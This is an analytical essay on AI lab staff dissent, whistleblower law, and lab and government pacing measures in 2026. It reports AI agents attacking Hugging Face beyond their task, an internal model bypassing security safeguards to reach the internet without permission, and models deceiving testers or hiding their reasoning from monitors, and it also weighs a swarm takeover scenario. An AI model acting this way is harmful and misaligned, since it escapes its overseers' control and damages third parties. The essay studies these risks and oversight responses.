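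The center's three specific charges are more useful than the names. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports them as follows:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first charge describes a real tension, but a company selling shares has to tell investors both what might make it money and what might go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The second charge is true, as Anthropic's own documents prove, but "quietly" is unfair because the company announced the change in a long post that explained its reasons.

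The charge about lobbying is the most debatable. Anthropic asked for substantial changes to SB 1047 in 2024, and after legislators made many of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It later endorsed SB 53, which no other major lab did. That record is better than OpenAI's, although critics can fairly say that the changes weakened SB 1047.

For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) interviewed three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic. They said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

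Adler's remark may reflect how likely Anthropic is to build superintelligence first, rather than a judgement that it is the most careless company. If superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, the company most likely to build it first is also the most likely to cause a catastrophe, even if it takes more precautions than anyone else. Someone could believe this and still prefer Anthropic to its rivals. Their objection would be to joining the race at all, and no improvement in Anthropic's testing would resolve it.

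Another worry was that shareholders would now push the company to go faster. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to help prevent this. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that one former employee told The Verge they did not believe the trust had "any meaningful power". It does have some formal powers. It approves certain risk reports, can demand that outsiders review them, and must approve the reviewers. Until the trustees and the executives disagree about something important, it is impossible to judge whether the trustees would use these powers against the executives.

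Anthropic defended itself with its race-to-the-top argument. "We remain true to our vision," a spokesperson told Nolan. At the stock exchange, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Eleven days later the company announced the delay to its next model, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. But investors didn't punish the company for a short delay, which makes it harder for executives to argue that market pressure makes one impossible.

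## Why worried staff stay, keep quiet or speak out

Most of the staff who backed Jacob Coxon's warning did so without resigning, even though they think what they are helping to build could kill everyone. Money partly explains this, but worried staff also have arguments for staying, some better than others.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty to the organisation makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain first. Managers listen more carefully to critics who could easily leave, but if the people who care most leave early, few critics remain.

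According to a New York Times story in the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI after his appeal to Sam Altman changed little. He told his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

Quitting is a weak form of protest in this industry because most people who leave one lab join another, which may hurt the old employer but doesn't slow the field. In July 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left Google for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

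Someone who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever the company builds. Hirschman also thought that people in this kind of position could find it harder to leave as things got worse, because they would feel more needed. He had in mind the American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Those officials may have been right to stay, but anyone who reasons this way can treat almost any bad news as another reason to stay.

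### The reasons for staying

The most common argument for staying is probably that a replacement would care less. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a version of it in 1973. His imaginary chemist, George, objects to chemical weapons but could get a job developing them, and learns that if he refuses, the job will go to someone more enthusiastic. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does. But even someone who cares only about results should ask whether the replacement would be as good at the job.

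Top AI researchers are often hard to replace. They are in such short supply that competition for them in 2025 drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). No company would pay that much for someone it could easily replace. A company that loses one of these researchers could hire another from a rival, but the rival would then have the vacancy. A leading capability researcher who quits the field therefore probably slows it a little. The argument that someone else would do the job anyway is stronger for an ordinary engineer whose job has hundreds of qualified applicants.

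The choice to stay or leave is different for safety researchers, because the company may need more of their work. If a careful researcher leaves, the company might hire someone less careful or leave the job empty. That is a decent reason to stay, as long as the company acts on what its safety researchers find and gives them the resources to find it. Jan Leike said OpenAI had not done this for his team.

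A more serious objection is that if all staff rely on the replacement argument, they may all carry on with work that most of them think is too dangerous. Suppose a company can find good replacements for 20 researchers a year. If ten leave, it replaces them all, and each of the ten can truthfully say that leaving made no difference. If 200 leave, 180 jobs stay empty. So the argument can hold for each person leaving alone even if it fails for a large group leaving together. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

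The objection gives worried staff a reason to find out how many colleagues would act with them. It doesn't show that any one person should resign, since a lone resignation might still change very little. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a survey that would have measured how many would join a collective stoppage of work on capabilities.

Another reason for staying is that safety research needs access to the best models. A researcher who wants to know whether an unreleased model deceives its testers has to work at the company or have its permission. Mowshowitz collected reactions to the July statement, including one from someone shocked by how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers they knew.

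This gives people who study the strongest models a good reason to stay, but it gives none to people who train them. The reason also weakens as companies let more outsiders in, which OpenAI began doing in November 2026.

Some staff think the benefits of AI justify the risk. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed the July statement but opposed stopping, and promised to stand with followers who want faster progress "on the side of eliminating death and disease". The hope is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the replacement argument. If someone else would do the job just as well, the cures will arrive at about the same time whether or not the employee stays. An employee who is hard to replace can claim to bring the cures sooner, but would also hasten the dangers.

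A person who stayed only for the money could give any of these reasons too. One way to tell the difference is to ask employees what would make them leave. If someone says in advance, "I will resign if we train a stronger model before we can monitor this one," colleagues can check whether they keep their word. An employee who can't name any such condition may still be sincere, but is more likely to be in Hirschman's trap.

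### Shares and pay

AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them gradually by staying. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. An engineer who left after one year would give up $3 million, or $9 million if the company's value had tripled by then. Fast growth therefore gives recent recruits a strong financial reason to stay, even if the company never raises anyone's pay.

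Reliable figures for individuals are rare. The packages worth hundreds of millions went to a small elite and are a poor guide to what a typical engineer would give up. Kokotajlo disclosed his own figure, about $1.7 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI, which was most of what he owned.

Some researchers want shares before their company goes public. According to Axios, others believe their skills will command high pay for only a few more years, because AI may soon do more of the work. A financial adviser told the outlet that even very successful engineers often ask what will happen if their earnings fall. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about people joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission.

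Top researchers told Axios that, besides money, they care about computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. These are also reasons to stay at a frontier lab, and higher pay elsewhere can't easily replace them.

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 may make it easier for some staff to leave. Companies usually stop employees from selling their shares for some months after a listing, but after that the shares are much easier to sell. If money was the main reason worried staff stayed, more of them should leave in 2027. If few do, that would be some evidence that they stayed for other reasons.

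### OpenAI's exit contracts

Employees who leave a company normally keep any equity that has vested. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit paperwork included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Departing staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, which for many was worth millions.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the contracts in Vox that month. Piper reported that the promise lasted for life, that people who broke it could also lose their equity, and that people who signed couldn't admit the agreement existed. This secrecy made the clause more effective. The public didn't know about it, so people who left quietly seemed to have nothing to complain about.

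Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose all his equity. After the Vox story, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It promised to remove the clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from their agreements. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about them.

Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but somebody at the company wrote those terms. The defence that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is also weak, because the threat alone could keep former employees quiet.

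After the change, former staff still had a duty not to reveal the company's private information, even without criticizing it. This duty is separate from a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism even if all the facts behind it are public. A former OpenAI employee can now call the company reckless but usually can't publish the test results that led to that opinion. This is probably one reason Coxon and others have offered so few documents.

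AI companies have good reasons to keep some secrets, since a stolen model or a description of how a model broke into a computer could help criminals. But managers can use secrecy rules against critics. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took this as a signal that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. Outsiders can't judge whether that is fair without knowing what information was involved. Even if the firings were justified, they could have made other employees more cautious about speaking.

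### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, and Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

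The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, enforce none, and never punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets.
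4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already promised to meet part of the letter's first demand. Its spokesperson responded that employees had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The signers wanted more, since they didn't think a company could be trusted to judge complaints about itself.

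The fourth request was the hardest for a company to accept, although the signers tried to limit it. They agreed that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. But someone has to decide when that process has failed, and an employee who loses an argument may well feel that it has. An independent organisation could judge this more fairly than the employee or the company, which makes the second request the most useful of the four.

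The letter's signers also wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity." A researcher who thinks a company is training models too fast usually can't point to a broken law, as an accountant reporting fraud can, because no law limits how fast models can be trained. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised the group for free, told The New York Times that employees were "an important line of safety defence" and needed to be able to speak without retribution.

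Two years later, Nanda and hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July statement on pacing. The 2024 letter had been much riskier to sign because it accused companies of silencing people, whereas OpenAI endorsed the July statement. Some staff had probably also become braver.

### What the law protects

No law in force in late 2026 clearly protects an employee whose only complaint is that AI development is too fast. For example, a Californian lab might be about to start a large training run that is legal, having followed its own safety framework. An engineer there thinks the company's monitoring isn't ready for a stronger model and wants it to wait three months, but nobody above the engineer agrees.

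California's SB 53 has protected some AI company staff since January 2026. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the law covers safety warnings only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It mainly protects people whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks, so an engineer who only trains models might not qualify.

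New York's general whistleblower law is broader in one respect, because it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. But it is of little use to someone who works in San Francisco. The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered reports that a company broke the EU AI Act since August 2026, but an American engineer would find it hard to enforce them against an American employer.

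Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill, in May 2025 with support from both parties, and 22 groups have backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later it was still in committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them their best chance of a vote. The protections were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them in late August.

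| Law | What staff can report | Does it protect this engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | Perhaps, if the engineer's job includes safety |
| New York's whistleblower law | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Perhaps, but only for someone working in New York |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the Act | No, unless the company neglected a duty such as assessing the model's risks |
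| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger that the company failed to deal with properly | Perhaps, if it becomes law |

Each "perhaps" also depends on whether the danger is specific. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53's threshold as too high, but an engineer who fears human extinction is already worried about more than 50 deaths. The difficulty is connecting those deaths to a particular training run. An engineer could do that by warning that "our monitors missed the last model's attack, and we're about to train a stronger one with the same monitors", but not by saying only that "the industry is moving too fast".

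The law therefore helps staff most when they complain that one release or training run is unsafe, and least when they call for every company to slow down. That is frustrating for someone like Coxon, but a regulator can check a specific warning much more easily.

It matters whom the engineer tells as well. The federal bill would protect reports to managers, regulators, the attorney general and Congress. It would not protect a public post, even if every other channel had failed, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They support the bill but want to close several gaps, and three of their points would affect this engineer directly:

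- The engineer would have to show that the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. Nobody knows what that means in practice, and a company could point to almost any response.
- A company that retaliated would owe double back pay, but courts haven't settled whether unvested shares count. An engineer who earned $400,000 in salary and $2 million in shares might recover $800,000 for a year out of work and still be far worse off.
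- The bill doesn't mention retaliation through immigration status. A foreign engineer who lost a job could also lose the right to live in the country.

Proving retaliation would remain difficult. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The bill would require an employee to show only that speaking up had contributed to the punishment. Gitau and colleagues would go further by presuming retaliation whenever a company punished someone within 90 days of speaking up, unless the company could prove otherwise.

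Anthropic's listing has given its staff one more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that its safety checks were sound, the law might protect an engineer who knew they weren't and reported it. A bill that members of Congress proposed in October 2026 would give similar protection to people who disclose wrongdoing at any company the Federal Trade Commission oversees, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). But like most whistleblower laws, the bill covers wrongdoing, and training a model quickly isn't wrongdoing in itself.

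### How much power staff have

Staff whom the law doesn't protect may still be safe because their company needs them. That need gave OpenAI's employees considerable power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and Altman returned within a week of his dismissal.

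The threat worked because it was easy to believe. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and almost everyone signed, so nobody stood out. They also had a financial reason to sign, since they had been about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and losing Altman put that sale in doubt.

A letter demanding a slowdown would have few of these advantages. Rivals would gladly hire the signers, but to work on stronger models. If the company gave in, its staff's shares might lose value. The 2023 letter also restored a chief executive whom Leike and Kokotajlo later accused of neglecting safety, so staff with power won't necessarily use it to make a company more cautious.

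Public attention returned to this subject after Coxon resigned. On 16 September 2026, CNN published a report on AI engineers' fears and leverage. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), which linked to it, noted that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice president of research, had expressed doubts hours before Coxon did. "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast," Clark wrote, but was unsure of the answer. Because Clark helps run OpenAI's research, the company can less easily ignore these doubts than those of a recent recruit.

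OpenAI's staff have since won some concessions. The company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, after some researchers openly criticised it. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the dispute through internal Slack messages. Some employees had already made personal political donations that went against their leaders' and matched those of Anthropic's staff, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026).

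Employees also told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI to work with state lawmakers on regulation instead of resisting it. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. OpenAI instead attributed its policies ultimately to what it sees in its own technology. Both explanations could be true, and Curi's sources also cited the public backlash against AI.

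These concessions concerned donations and laws, and none of them slowed a training run. A company gives up much less by cancelling a donation than by delaying its next model, so a cancelled donation is weak evidence that staff could obtain a delay.

A company can also welcome criticism without acting on it. OpenAI's spokesperson called the debate inside the company "a good thing". Hirschman described how the US government tolerated a few official doubters during the Vietnam War. Their colleagues expected them to object, discounted the objections, and felt better for having heard them. The Brockman case suggests that OpenAI's critics have more influence than those doubters did, at least over politics.

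Automated research may weaken the influence of worried staff. Suppose AI makes each researcher four times as productive, which was the median estimate in Anthropic's March poll and is probably too high. If half of a lab's researchers walked out, the rest could still do twice as much as the full staff did without AI. So even if half the researchers at every lab walked out, AI would still advance faster than it did a few years ago.

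A walkout at one company would still hurt it, because it would do only half as much research as a rival of the same size whose staff stayed, and executives in a race care about how they compare with rivals. Partial automation could even make some people more valuable, if they supply the new ideas that AI is still bad at producing. Staff will lose most of their leverage only when a company can replace them by buying more computers. Nobody knows when that will be, so anyone who plans to stay until the danger is obvious risks leaving too late to slow anything down.

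## What companies and governments have done in response

Worried staff who stay at a lab are relying on someone to slow AI development in time. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some training and proposed limits for the whole industry, and politicians in Washington and three states had taken up the subject. But the delays lasted only weeks, and no American law yet limited how fast a company could train a stronger model.

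### OpenAI's partial halt

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks but continued some other work. Kahn (2026) reported the halt on 18 August, and ten days later the company began training a stronger model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

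Anthropic had also paused some training by the start of September. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw both companies' pauses as a direct result of the July staff statement. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered whether this was a success story, but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

The incidents are a simpler explanation. The statement contained no requests to the companies, and OpenAI stopped only after its agents had broken into another company's systems. At most, the statement may have made a pause easier to announce, because both companies had already endorsed it.

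### Amodei's September plan

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. One of his two reasons for wanting slower progress was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought OpenAI's agents had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This was a personal worry rather than a calculation, but he urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

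Amodei also explained why he had thought a slowdown made little sense when others first proposed one in 2023. The models of the time couldn't deceive or hack significantly, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument for slowing down than danger alone because it includes a specific use for the extra time.

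His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verifying them seriously.

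Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was a sensible place to start because nobody can trust a limit on progress unless someone inside each company can check it. By the end of November, evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working inside Anthropic, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Nvidia sells the chips that companies train AI on, so Huang had a commercial reason to object. Neither Musk's post nor Altman's remark committed their companies to a particular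 delay.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, and journalists disagreed about what he had delayed. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay to training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a delay to release. Nolan used "release" in the headline but described a delay to training, and Johnson treated it as a delay to a finished model's release and its use by staff.

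Amodei announced several separate measures. The six weeks apply to pretraining, which had not begun. He also wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model". Both must concern other models, because a company can't release or deploy a model it hasn't trained.

| Stage | What Anthropic did | For how long |
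|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next generation | Moved the start from November to January | At least six weeks, or longer if safety and security aren't good enough by then |
| Using a new model to improve future ones | Added a waiting period | 14 days after training, as an experiment |
| Using a frontier model inside the company | Limited its use | While staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls |
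| Releasing new frontier models to the public | Paused general release | Until its misuse classifiers improve |

Misuse classifiers are programs that try to detect when a customer wants help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. They do little about a model that misbehaves on its own inside the company, so the pause in releases addresses a different concern from the one most staff have raised. The other three measures are much more relevant to the staff's concern.

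Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security work. Nolan reports that dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, had already switched with no fixed end date. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 others were now following them, including several of the most senior people in capabilities. These moves may matter more than the six-week delay, which postpones only one training run, because senior researchers who change jobs stop making the discoveries that would have made later runs stronger.

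Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the company had plenty of useful work to do with its extra time.

### The laws Amodei wants

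Most of the November essay was about legislation. Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law that would cover companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks every time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models and can have dangerous ones blocked, including inside the company.
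3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A company must wait before it uses a much stronger model to build even stronger ones.
5. The law slows the frontier as a whole.

The fourth and newest principle is a waiting period for new models. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations, so a ban on every form of recursive self-improvement would also prohibit a lot of harmless work. But Amodei thinks no company should let a model build its successor with no human involved. A waiting period would separate these two cases without anyone having to classify each use. He suggested starting with 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, staff could still study the new model and use it for safety work.

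Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times saw this as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said that the period might get longer, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Amodei was open to two methods for the fifth principle. The law could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He preferred the second because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer. Its weakness is that inspectors would have to judge whether the safety improvements match, which is harder than counting chips.

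### How much time these delays buy

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's computer model of AI progress. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

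The number is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, and whatever they discover can go into the run when it starts. The model arrives later but is somewhat better than it would have been without the delay.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland's group estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume the wait applies to each small improvement. If the wait covered only major new models, a company could divide its progress into small steps and hardly wait at all.

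The mathematician Olle Häggström reached a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI would need six more generations to reach a decisive level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 km/h is more accurate.

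Both critics want a stop. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. It believes making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small" and never says this would take so long. If he is right, a few months could be a useful share of the time needed. On Lifland's view, Anthropic's measures are mainly good practice for something much larger, which is roughly how he describes the 14-day trial.

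The six weeks could be worth more than the model's estimate, which counts only the delay to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also wanted to make its next AI model harder to steal and better aligned, and six weeks of that work could reduce the risk even if the capabilities arrived no later.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how far it exceeds human abilities. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. According to Constantin (2026),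 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. That is a stronger promise than Pachocki's offer to withhold scaling as needed, but the value of such a promise depends on how good the test is for when control is at risk. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) had proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text.

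To calculate it, researchers give the model a text it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.) For *N* words with probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*,

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose the text has two words. An older model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the model's perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. Its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. A newer model gave both words a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the older model and 0.69 for the newer one.

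Pachocki published the figures for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

Companies would agree on a level of perplexity and promise not to go below it until they had met an agreed safety milestone for understanding and monitoring their models, however long that took. If the first limit were 0.1 below the log-perplexity of today's best model, companies would reach it in less than eight months at the new speed, compared with about four and a half years at the old one. Unlike a fixed waiting period, this kind of limit adjusts to the speed of progress.

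It would also directly address one reason models are becoming harder to monitor, which is that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing anything down.

Publishing the figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because rivals can now see roughly where it stands. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Kokotajlo, usually a harsh critic of OpenAI, thanks the company and says it had shared more than Anthropic.

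### Jared Kaplan's objections

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would have drawbacks that other measures would have to make up for.

The most obvious problem with a perplexity limit is that perplexity describes a model after pretraining and doesn't reflect anything it learns later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a company could have gone from one to the other without breaking a perplexity limit.

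Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. An inspector would probably catch that trick, but subtler ones exist.

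According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning. This could undermine the purpose of the limit, since reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat and give them more control over what they write in their reasoning. The resulting models might hide more. Labs could also find better pretraining methods while the limit was in place and make a sudden leap once it loosened.

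Pachocki had already named four difficulties, according to Larsen and colleagues. One was progress outside pretraining, and another was that nobody can tell from a perplexity figure which dangerous things a model can do. Companies would also struggle to compare figures, because OpenAI measured its own on private code that rivals can't use. The last was that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so a drop of 0.1 might be a small part of the remaining progress or most of it.

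Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among models that anyone can download, he found that those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best ones, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true at the frontier, a perplexity limit would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. It would probably do less, because companies would move money and staff to unrestricted methods.

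Halving the speed would still do far more than a single six-week delay. These objections therefore do little to justify rejecting a perplexity limit, though they are good reasons to combine it with other limits, such as one on reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues largely agree. They think the limit would be good, though less good than other ways of pacing, and could form part of a better system.

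### The Trump administration

The Trump administration opposes an American pause, mainly because of China, and has dismissed the companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption. In August David Sacks complained that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. According to Parekh, Washington called the September essay a hoax.

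Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also applauded the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Johnson reports that Amodei wants an existing federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a training pause is justified, although Congress would first have to give it that power.

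The administration has therefore accepted some of the inspection that pacing would need but rejected a slowdown. The two positions are fairly compatible. The July staff statement also asked for the means to slow down without asking for a slowdown, and evaluators are useful to a government that wants to know what American companies have built. But White House advice doesn't bind a company as a law would.

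### Congress and the states

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, backed the staff statement a week after it appeared. In Gottheimer (2026), *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, he correctly described it as a request for tools to manage the rate of automated AI development. He also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", especially in national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. The signers had not asked for these rules, which could make AI safer without slowing its development.

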